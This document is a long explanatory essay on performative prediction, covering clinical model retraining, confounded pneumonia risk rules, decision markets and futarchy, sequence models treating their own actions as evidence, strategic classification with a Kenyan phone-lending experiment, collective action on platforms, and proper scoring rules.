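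A hospital that mistakes successful treatment for model error may retrain a model that was working. The new training data include patients who looked very ill but recovered because the old model's warnings led to treatment, which makes it harder to learn who would be at risk without treatment.

Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this in 2023 with data from 130,000 critical-care admissions. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care. After one retraining, a model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, which is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. Lower specificity means more false alarms.

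One model can also spoil the data for another. After a kidney-injury model had been in use, Vaid and colleagues built a new model to predict death, and the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When the hospital introduced both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid calls this "a model-eat-model world". He recommends that hospitals track which patients the predictions have affected.

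Scotland's health service faced this problem when it replaced a risk model. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of a national risk score, which researchers developed while family doctors could see scores from the third. If doctors used the old scores to keep some high-risk patients out of hospital, a model trained on the resulting records could underestimate those patients' risk once doctors no longer had the old scores.

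The effect appears to be smaller at a Toronto hospital that has used the CHARTwatch model since October 2020 to warn staff when patients on medical wards may deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of them. The researchers then simulated retraining under different assumptions about how often an alert saves a patient, and an assumed rate of 10% came closest to what they had observed.

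Any single retraining of CHARTwatch changed its AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over repeated retraining. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. The small effect is plausible if most alerts do not change what happens to the patient. But the estimate comes from 100 alerts at one hospital, and AUC can miss part of the damage. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated feedback and found that false alarms increased with each update, while AUC was misleading about how well the models were working.

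Colacci and colleagues also tried leaving out every patient who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert might have prevented it. They report that this may help, but it also removes false alarms. If 40 of 100 flagged patients deteriorate, 10 avoid it because of the alert and 50 were never in danger, only the 40 who deteriorated stay in the data. A model trained on those records could greatly overestimate the risk of similar patients.

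### When a trial confirms what a wider release defeats

Developers often test a model on a small group before releasing it more widely, but the group may react differently from everyone else. For example, the navigation app that jams a country road could look accurate in a trial with a few hundred users, because they would be too few to block the road.

In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues study how much a company can learn from such a sample. They prove upper limits on a model's error when the sample, the wider population or both react to its predictions. In the worst case allowed by one of these limits, the sample makes the predictions come true while the population does the opposite. Retraining on the sample then makes the model look better and better while moving it away from one that would work for the population. This case is a theoretical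 possibility, and the researchers did not observe it in real users.

Their limits have one part for sampling error and another for people's reactions. Collecting more data shrinks the first part. The second part depends on the fraction of people in the sample whose data change after a prediction, and it does not shrink if that fraction stays the same. A company that doubles its test group may therefore gain very little certainty.

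Rodemann and colleagues illustrated this with German employment records. A job centre might use a model to predict who will stay unemployed and offer training to those at highest risk. In a group of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, some data changed for 1,816 (3%) within 14 days. The researchers treated these changes as reactions to predictions, because records of real past predictions are usually unavailable. With 95% confidence, the model's average loss on the original population would exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.3. Sampling error accounted for only 0.01 of this bound, and the reactions for 0.29. The guarantee is loose, since a model that predicts 50% for everyone has a loss of 0.69 on the same scale.

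In a second group, Rodemann and colleagues simulated offering training to between 1% and 50% of job seekers and assumed that everyone who received it found work. The more people the programme helped, the weaker the guarantee became. They advise using the version of the model fitted before anyone reacted when making predictions about new people, because it has the tightest guarantee. The later data are still useful for estimating how many people will react when the job centre's model is introduced nationwide.

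## Correlations that mislead once someone acts on them

A model can mislead its users before it has influenced anyone, because its training data already reflect decisions that people made without it. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large health-care project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned the rule that people with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below that of other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule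 to send patients with asthma home would have withheld the intensive care that lowered their death rate.

### Past cases and new actions

P(Y | X) is the chance of an outcome Y among past cases with features X. P(Y | X, do(A)) is the chance of Y if someone takes action A in every such case, whatever they would otherwise have done. If X is asthma, Y is death and A is sending the patient home, the rule gave the right P(Y | X), but the hospital needed to know P(Y | X, do(A)).

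The two differ because of confounding, in which two things are correlated because of a common cause or past decisions, not because one causes the other. Asthma was correlated with survival because doctors had responded to the asthma.

Giving the model the treatment as an extra input may not help. Suppose doctors had sent home the mildest tenth of asthma patients, of whom 4% died, and kept the rest in hospital, where 5% died. In the data, home would look slightly safer. But if the hospital then sent everyone with asthma home, far more than 4% could die, because the patients it used to keep were sicker. The death rate among patients whom doctors sent home is a good guide to the effect of sending people home only if, among patients with the same recorded features, the doctors' choices were unrelated to how ill the patients were.

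### What the asthma rule could have done

Suppose a hospital follows the rule and keeps retraining its model. In this invented example, 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% die at home, and the hospital sends home anyone with a predicted risk below 10%. The old records all come from patients in intensive care, so the model predicts 5%. The hospital sends asthma patients home, and 20% of them die. The retrained model then predicts 20%, so the next group goes to intensive care and 5% die. Retraining on those results brings the prediction back to 5%. The predictions alternate like those of the school that helped students above a cutoff. Over many rounds, 12.5% of asthma patients die on average, compared with 5% before the hospital had a model.

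Fitting each model to all the past data stops the swings but doesn't prevent the extra deaths. If every round has the same number of patients, the prediction settles near 10%, and the hospital ends up sending home about a third of asthma patients. The average death rate is then 10%, which matches the prediction and is twice the rate under the doctors' original practice.

A model of asthma patients' risk of dying if sent home would predict 20% whatever the hospital did, and every asthma patient would get intensive care. Only 5% of them would die, so the model would look wrong on the usual measures. The hospital would also have no new cases at home to check it against. To get them, it would have to send some asthma patients home at random, and Caruana notes that collecting the correct data for asthma would be unethical.

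In the real project, the researchers noticed the asthma rule before any hospital used it. Their most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. They assumed the networks had learned the rule too. They could have corrected that, but they couldn't find out what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix this by changing a single weight.

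Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate but still readable model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. The model adds up a separate risk score for each feature and for a few pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each score on a graph. It again rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients with these conditions also get earlier or more aggressive care.

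A doctor can delete the asthma score or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting it only makes the model ignore asthma. Raising it by the right amount requires an estimate of asthma patients' risk without intensive care, which the records do not contain. Both fixes also depend on someone noticing the problem. The asthma score stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge, but a misleading score that fitted doctors' expectations could easily go unnoticed.

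### Accurate models that pick the wrong patients

The asthma rule would have produced a visible error, with 20% of patients dying after a prediction of 5%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues, describes harm that a common check can miss. In its hypothetical example, a hospital wants to spare some patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of palliative radiotherapy. It predicts six-month survival from each patient's tumour growth rate and treats only those predicted to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it helps most.

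Suppose that half the patients have each kind of tumour and that radiotherapy makes no difference to patients with slow-growing tumours. The results could be as follows (the survival rates are invented).

| | Everyone treated | Model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Overall survival | 50% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

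The AUC (counting ties between patients as half) rises because using the model has widened the gap between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this for two groups of patients. Before they have the model, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome, and the mix of patients stays the same. If treatment does not lower the chance of the outcome in either group, AUC cannot fall. Patients can still be harmed. When the outcome is a good one, this happens if using the model leads doctors to withdraw a treatment that was helping or add one that hurts. Neither condition depends on accuracy on past data, so a model that passed every test on old records could still be harmful.

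The researchers also work out what a change in AUC means in each situation.

| Patients selected for treatment | Practice before the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| High risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| High chance of a good outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| High chance of a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

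The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row. In simulations limited to treatments that help on average, some harmful models raised AUC by more than 0.1, and harm occurred even without large differences between the groups in how well treatment worked. The table is less useful for a real hospital, where doctors have usually treated some patients and not others.

A calibration check would have caught the radiotherapy error. If a model is calibrated, 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival, for example, will survive. Here only 20% did. But good calibration is not evidence of benefit either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after deployment, it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A model that is calibrated before deployment and then helps or harms patients must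 therefore lose its calibration. With more than two groups, gains and losses among patients with the same score could cancel out, so a model that changed outcomes could still look calibrated.

The researchers prefer to test a model with a trial that gives randomly chosen clinicians access to it and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is weaker evidence, because other things may change at the same time. They found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrated on measuring predictive performance, which cannot replace such a trial.

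### Forecasts read as advice

Both past decisions and expectations about future ones can mislead a model. A forecast of what will happen if someone takes an action can reflect the reasons they would take it, as well as the action's effects. Economists and bloggers have debated this problem in connection with decision markets.

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a 40% chance. A conditional market refunds all trades unless some condition is met. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to advise decision makers, and he later called the use of this idea in government "futarchy". For example, a company's board could open one market on the share price if it fires the chief executive and another on the share price if it keeps him.

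Suppose replacing a company's chief executive would add $5 to its share price in any circumstances. The board will soon see confidential sales figures, which are equally likely to be good or bad. Traders expect the board to dismiss him only if the figures are bad.

| Sales figures | Share price if he stays | Share price if he goes |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $100 | $105 |
| Bad | $60 | $65 |

Traders will pay $65 in the dismissal market and $100 in the other, because a dismissal would mean the figures were bad. A board that relied on these prices would conclude that dismissing him would cost $35 a share. But averaged over good and bad figures, the share would be worth $85 without him and $80 with him.

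Decision theorists disagree over the same gap between evidence and effect. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, while causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. Huw Price (2011) explains that Newcomb problems depend on this apparent conflict. In the original problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Taking only the closed box is evidence that it contains the million, but taking both yields a thousand dollars more whatever the closed box contains. The board's problem is easier because, once it has seen bad figures, it can compare $65 with $60, and both theories recommend dismissal. The market prices mislead the board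 only because the traders do not know the figures.

Hanson recognised this problem early, and his slides for a talk, *Conditional Markets*, list it as "decision selection bias". Critics thought it more serious than he did. A writer using the name Anders_H argued in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) that the bias could lead a society governed by futarchy to make the wrong choice. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), compared conditional markets to observational studies. People with high vitamin D levels, for instance, are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. A contract that pays out if a stranger dies should therefore have a lower price if it is conditional on high vitamin D. This holds even if traders think vitamin D does nothing, because people with high levels also tend to be richer and thinner.

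### The debate of 2025

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), Dynomight argues that the problem remains even if the market makes the decision, which keeps any board's private knowledge out of it. In one example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, and coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. When trading closes, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all trades on the other coin.

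Coin A is the better choice for anyone who does not know which kind of coin B is. But suppose traders will find out before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price will rise to $1 and the contract will pay out. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A, and anyone who bought B will get a refund. A trader who buys B early at any price below $1 therefore cannot lose money.

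Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, ran this market and planned to reveal B's nature a day before the market closed. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders quickly pushed coin B to 90%. The newsletter nonetheless compares the test to gerrymandering, since both expose a real weakness that takes some contrivance to produce. In another Manifold experiment, traders used conditional markets to choose their moves in a best-of-seven match of rock, paper, scissors and won 4–3. Random play would win such a match half the time.

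In Bailey's market, the early prices were badly wrong, but by the close traders knew which coin was better. Dynomight then proposed a version in which the final decision can be wrong too. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1 the market closes at once, and on a 2 the organiser reveals B's nature, so the close is as likely to come before the revelation as after it. If p is a fair price for B before anyone knows, then

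p = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41p).

The first term covers an early close, when a B contract is worth 59 cents. The second covers an early revelation, after which the contract pays $1 or the buyer gets p back. Solving for p gives 74 cents, while A is worth 60 cents, so after an early close the organiser flips B, the worse coin. Here that lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but a trick coin with a 45% chance of landing heads would still trade at 62 cents, above coin A.

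In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices in both versions are heavily biased. He says the bias arises when traders set a price before new information arrives and the decision then depends on that information. To avoid this, he advises announcing the decision just before making it and letting people with inside information trade. If the board's members traded on bad sales figures before deciding, the two prices would move to $65 and $60 and would indicate the right decision. If the best time to decide isn't known in advance, Hanson would open a market at each possible time, with waiting as a third option.

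These remedies work in the examples, although a company would need a legal way to let insiders trade on secret figures. Their wider use depends on how often real decisions can meet Hanson's conditions. Dynomight's post gives a reason for doubt, since no change to the payouts can fix a market that refunds everyone when it is cancelled. The contract is worth the same to two traders who agree about what will happen if the trade goes ahead, even if they disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

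### Deciding at random

If a coin toss decides whether the chief executive is dismissed, his dismissal is no evidence about the sales figures. Contracts that pay only after a coin toss would be worth $85 and $80, the correct values. But few organisations want to make important decisions this way. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests the less drastic method of randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change.

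Reversing some dismissals at random would do little in the example if the contracts stayed the same. With 5% reversed, the price for keeping the chief executive would fall only from $100 to about $98, because the figures would still be good in most cases where he stayed. A separate contract that paid only after a random reversal would be worth $60, which the board could compare with $65 for a dismissal. A reader raises the same point in a comment on the post, asking whether the market would have to be conditional on the random decision.

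*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a later critique, argues that such contracts invite manipulation. Suppose a government picks a contractor by coin toss 1% of the time and settles bets only in those cases. In the other 99% of cases, it refunds the bets and chooses the contractor with the higher market price 80% of the time. An inferior firm that props up its own price would win the contract through the market 79% of the time and lose its stake only 0.5% of the time. It could profitably stake up to about 158 times the contract's value. Honest traders could match such sums more easily if they could pledge the same money in many markets at once, since nearly all the markets would refund it.

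According to the critique, a market can also create the bias by itself. Suppose traders must decide whether to build a bronze bull that would cost more than it brings in. If they believe a market would approve such a waste only in a strong economy, contracts conditional on approval will trade higher and the bull will get built. This requires approval to reveal something traders don't already know. Hanson's point about timing is that approval would reveal little if they could keep trading until the decision. The critique's reply is that each trader must still allow for what the others may know.

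Evidence from real organisations is scarce. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like a car feature if the company tested it. Low-priced contracts were still overpriced, and the critique suggests that employees assumed a feature was valuable if Ford decided to test it. But Ford may also have refunded trades on features it never showed to customers, which would have made low-priced contracts safer to hold.

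### A model that learns from its own choices

An artificial agent can make the same mistake about its own actions. A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts each item in a series from the items before it. If it is trained on recordings of an expert, it can imitate the expert by carrying out the actions it predicts. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* how this can fail even when the model's predictions are perfect.

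In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The training data come from an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. Let θ be the position of the prize, a the box opened and o what was in it. When the model watches the expert, P(o = prize | a) is 1, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. The model itself does not know the position, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it predicts the prize with certainty whichever box it picked. The correct probability is

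P(o = prize | do(a)) = Σ P(o = prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2,

where the sum runs over the two positions of the prize. The calculation keeps the original belief about θ, because a choice made in ignorance of θ is no evidence about it.

The error can also persist despite contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The model starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best, then picks machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall to 8%, because a loss is three times as likely on a bad machine. But if the model treats its own pick as the expert's, it also counts the pick as evidence for machine 3, since the expert is six times as likely to pick a machine if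 it is the best. The probability then rises to 33% despite the loss, and the model becomes more likely to pick machine 3 again.

The paper includes three simulated runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model counted its own picks as evidence, it got stuck on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it mostly chose the best machine by the end of all three. Six runs are only an illustration, but the calculation above shows why the results differ.

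The fix is to mark the model's own outputs as interventions and leave out the factor P(a | θ) when updating the belief about θ. The model can then learn from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them. Labelling the actions in the data is not enough, because the model has to learn what the label implies. Ortega and colleagues teach it this by training it alongside the expert. The model predicts the expert's next action and then takes its own action, which becomes part of the history. The expert then reveals what it would have done, and the training penalises the model for giving that action a low probability. For observations, the model trains on what actually happened.

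This training needs an expert who can respond to the model's mistakes. If there are only recordings, the model may choose a different action from the recorded one, and the rest of the recording then no longer applies. Switching to another recording that contains the model's action doesn't help, because the prize may have been in a different place. Ortega and colleagues described this as an open problem, and more data cannot solve it without some assumption about what the expert knew.

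Language models have a similar problem because their own words become part of the text they use to predict the next ones. The 2021 paper opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it has tacos instead, and then says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question. The researchers expect the error to be small when the rest of the conversation makes the hidden facts clear, and larger when it leaves them ambiguous.

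### When prediction is enough

People can make many decisions without knowing what causes the outcome. A hospital can use the 5% figure for pneumonia patients with asthma to predict next month's pneumonia deaths among them under its current practice. An insurer can also safely use the asthma rule to estimate the cost of past practice, as long as it does not alter anyone's care. A rain forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one does not affect the weather.

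When an action does affect the outcome, past data can still be enough to estimate the effect if the records include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. For patients with the same records, P(Y | X, A) then equals P(Y | X, do(A)). Each action must also have been taken often enough for every kind of patient, just as a bank must have approved some applicants like the ones it rejects to learn whether they would repay. Random assignment removes the need to record what influenced the choice, because nothing about the patient affects which action is assigned.

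*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a forecast does not change its own target if it is conditional on facts that separate the forecast from the outcome. Suppose a predicted risk affects a patient only through her treatment. If doctors choose the treatment using only the forecast and her recorded features, her risk given those features and the treatment is the same whatever the forecast was. But if they also respond to unrecorded signs of illness, a new forecast changes which patients they send home, which changes the death rate among those patients.

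A prediction of risk can sometimes stand in for a prediction of benefit. Doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. If a drug cut everyone's risk by a quarter, a person with a 20% risk would gain five percentage points and a person with a 4% risk would gain only one, so ranking people by risk would also rank them by benefit. Researchers still have to establish in trials that the effect is roughly proportional, and the model has to predict the risk without the drug. In the radiotherapy example, the patients with the best predicted survival had the least to gain from treatment.

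## People who adapt in order to be scored better

A correlation can also break down because the people it describes find out about it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children tend to do better at school when their parents own many books. A school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will do well. But books are cheap, and parents who knew the rule could buy many books that nobody reads.

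Suppose that half the applicants would do well. Of these, 80% come from homes with many books, compared with 20% of the other applicants. An applicant from a home with many books then has an 80% chance of doing well. If half the families with few books buy more, that chance falls to 60%. If they all do, it falls to 50%, and the school learns nothing from the number of books. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

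### The game between a lender and an applicant

Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which an institution publishes a rule for accepting people and applicants then respond to it. Each applicant can change her features, and does so if acceptance is worth more to her than the money or effort the change takes. The institution wants to accept the people who qualified on their original features, so it has to anticipate these changes when it chooses its rule. The best rule is therefore the performatively optimal one.

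In an invented example, a lender wants to accept everyone with a credit score of at least 60. A loan is worth $520 to each applicant. For $50 a point, applicants can raise their scores by opening extra accounts, which doesn't make them any more likely to repay. If the cutoff is 60, an applicant with a score of 52 pays $400 for eight points and gets the loan. Anyone with a score of at least 50 but below 60 can gain by doing the same.

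The lender responds by raising the cutoff to 70. The applicant with 52 would now need 18 points, which cost $900, so she gives up. Someone with 60 pays $500 for ten points, but someone with 59 would have to pay $550 and doesn't. The lender now accepts exactly the people it wanted. However, an applicant with an original score of 64, who would have qualified for free under the old cutoff, has to pay $300.

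Raising the cutoff works perfectly only because everyone pays the same price per point. Suppose wealthier applicants pay $25 a point, perhaps because they can spare money for deposits.

| Cutoff | Lowest original score accepted at $50 a point | Lowest original score accepted at $25 a point | Applicant with 64 at $50 a point | Applicant with 64 at $25 a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 40 | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
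| 70 | 60 | 50 | Pays $300 | Pays $150 |
| 80 | 70 | 60 | Gives up | Pays $400 |

No single cutoff is right for both groups. With a cutoff of 70, the lender accepts wealthier applicants whose original scores were in the 50s. With a cutoff of 80, it rejects other applicants whose original scores were in the 60s, even though it wanted to accept them.

Hardt and colleagues proved that an institution can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule if applicants' costs have a simple form, such as when going from 50 books to 100 costs only the price of the extra books. For general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. The theory also assumes that applicants know the rule exactly. Podimata (2025) points out in a survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, that they seldom do.

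### Who pays for a stricter rule

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden of a rule as the average amount that qualified people would have to spend to be sure of acceptance. Suppose the qualified applicants in the lending example have scores spread evenly from 60 to 99. At a cutoff of 60, the burden is zero. At 70, it is about $69 for those who pay $50 a point and $34 for those who pay $25. At 80, it is about $263 and $131, so raising the cutoff from 70 to 80 almost quadruples the gap between the groups.

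Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, an institution that becomes more accurate by accounting for gaming always increases the social burden. The most accurate rule imposes the largest burden of any rule worth considering. They suggest a cutoff between the one that ignores gaming and the one that maximises accuracy. They also find that the burden can fall mostly on disadvantaged groups, and illustrate this with American credit-score data.

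### Gaming and improvement

The applicants in the lending example changed their scores but not their chance of repaying. Other changes are useful, such as studying for an entrance exam. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) calls a change gaming if it affects the prediction but not the outcome, and improvement if it also makes the outcome better. The paper measures the improvement that a rule produces as the average outcome after people adapt minus the average outcome before.

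Their main example is a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can use. Contributing may make people better engineers, or people who are already good engineers may contribute more. Suppose 40% of applicants could do the job before the company announced its rule. If contributing builds skill, the share might rise to 46% as applicants contribute more; otherwise it stays at 40%. The company's old records could look the same in both cases, so they may not show whether the rule would help.

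Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that produce improvement is at least as hard as discovering what causes what. If the company had a procedure that always found such a rule or correctly reported that none exists, it could apply the procedure to a case in which applicants can change only their open-source contributions. The procedure would find a rule if contributing builds skill, and would otherwise report that none exists. By solving a series of such problems, the company could map the causes among all its variables, so reliably designing good incentives requires causal knowledge.

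The company needs to know which features in the rule cause skill, but also which ones applicants can change and how much effort or money each change takes. A high score on a coding test doesn't make anyone a better engineer, but rewarding it will improve applicants' skills if practising is the easiest way to raise it. If buying leaked answers is easier, applicants will do that instead.

Institutions can sometimes get this knowledge from their own rules. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes earlier methods for learning about causes by varying the rule over time or by treating published rules as natural experiments. For example, if a lender starts to reward a behaviour for reasons unrelated to its applicants, later repayments can show whether the behaviour helps people repay. Both methods covered only predictions of quantities, not yes-or-no decisions.

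### A field experiment in Kenya

Many Kenyans borrow through apps that score them by how they use their phones. The lenders keep their scoring rules secret, but people can still work them out. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions for months, then took $30,000 in a day.

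Researchers ran an experiment in Nairobi to see whether a rule could stay accurate after people learned it. They had 1,557 smartphone owners install an app that recorded their calls, texts and other phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid weekly rewards of up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10.

The researchers first offered randomly chosen rewards for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, to measure how hard each behaviour was to change. Their estimates imply that a reward of one shilling per item would lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week but make only two more calls. People at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

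The researchers then used these costs to build rules that allow for manipulation. With a single behaviour x, a rule pays a + bx, and y is the payment that the person should get. Standard fitting chooses a and b to minimise the average of (y − a − bx)². If c measures how costly the behaviour is to change, a person who knows the rule moves from x to x + b/c. The robust method therefore minimises the average of

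(y − a − b(x + b/c))².

If c were the same for everyone, manipulation would add the same amount to every x, and adjusting a would cancel it. Because c varies, some people with high values of x are merely good at gaming. The robust method usually gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to change. But it can give a behaviour more weight if the people the institution wants to reward find it easiest to change, because manipulation then helps identify them.

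In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners or highly intelligent. The researchers randomly assigned people to a standard or a robust rule and showed some of them the exact formula. The standard income rule added about 0.6 shillings for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.4 for each text sent. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls but cut the general penalty for sending texts to 0.1 shillings.

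The table gives the typical error in the payments across all the characteristics tested (the square root of the average squared error).

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Participants did not see the formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Revealing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. When the robust rule was revealed, its error was only 9.3% higher than that of the standard rule kept secret. When people couldn't see the formula, they often guessed wrong about what would help them, and only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% when they could see it.

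The robust rule's advantage is clear only when the results for all the characteristics are combined. For income alone, its error was $0.19 lower than the revealed rule's, about the size of the statistical uncertainty in each figure. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so neither rule could identify high earners well. A real lender with better predictions and larger loans might face more determined gaming.

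The method also requires an institution to measure how hard each behaviour is to manipulate, which here took weeks of paid experiments. In a 2026 online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues test the cheaper option of asking people hypothetical questions. The answers greatly understated how much harder calls are to manipulate than texts. Even so, their model predicts an error of $3.64 for a revealed income rule based on the survey, compared with $3.59 for one based on the experiment and $3.88 for the standard rule.

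Many companies retrain their models instead of anticipating manipulation. Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining with three behaviours, in a case chosen because manipulation does great damage there. The standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people reacted to it. Retraining made the rule alternate between high and low weights on the most easily changed behaviour, and the error was still above 1,000 after 1,000 rounds. The robust rule had an error of about 7.

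### Changing what the next model learns

The applicants and phone users above acted alone and took the rule as given. A group can coordinate changes to its members' data to influence the next model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this algorithmic collective action. They describe efforts to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms and to get more exposure for little-known musicians. In the mathematical model they present, α is the fraction of the population that takes part, and the platform trains on a mixture of the group's altered data and everyone else's ordinary data.

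The fraction needed depends on how much ordinary data the group has to outweigh. Suppose a music platform recommends whichever song most often comes next in users' playlists. A certain hit appears in 1% of playlists, and the same song follows it in 30% of those. Fans who want a different song recommended after the hit have to outnumber the 0.3% of other playlists that contain this pair, so α must be just under 0.3%, or about 3,000 playlists in a million. If they instead put their song after one that appears in only one playlist in 10,000, about 30 playlists are enough, but their song then reaches a much smaller audience.

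The strategy can also work on real recommendation models, which do more than count pairs of songs. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports experiments with an industry-scale model that suggests songs to continue a playlist. Adding one song to randomly chosen playlists in the training data made the model recommend that song more often and left other users' recommendations largely unchanged. Altering one playlist had little effect, so fans would have to coordinate. The researchers altered the data themselves and left building an app to organise real fans for future work.

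*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) shows how members of a collective can pool their data to estimate which strategy will work best and how likely it is to succeed. It concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. This makes sense if the fraction of users taking part stays the same, since the collective then has more members and more data to learn from.

Groups can also interfere with each other. In experiments with text classification and recommendation, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found cases where a group that succeeded almost 100% of the time alone succeeded only about 25% of the time when a second group was active. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) derive limits on a group's influence over a classifier. The group can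 calculate these limits while knowing only part of what the other groups are doing.

People can influence a model through their ratings as well as through the records it is trained on. Researchers have shown that feedback from ordinary users can change a language model's responses to all users.

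## Whether a forecaster rewarded for accuracy gains by misreporting

Applicants who learn a scoring formula can change their behaviour to get a better score. A forecaster whose forecasts affect what happens can likewise improve her score by choosing the forecast that makes the outcome easy to predict. Clients who pay for forecasts usually encourage honesty with a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster maximises her expected reward by reporting her true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome.

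### How scoring rules reward honesty

Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who reports a chance p pays the squared loss as a penalty. If she believes the chance is q, her expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the loss from misreporting. It is zero only if p = q, so an honest report gives her the smallest loss. The second term is the loss from the uncertainty of the event itself, which remains even if her report is perfect.

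The logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models, scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under this rule, too, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes.

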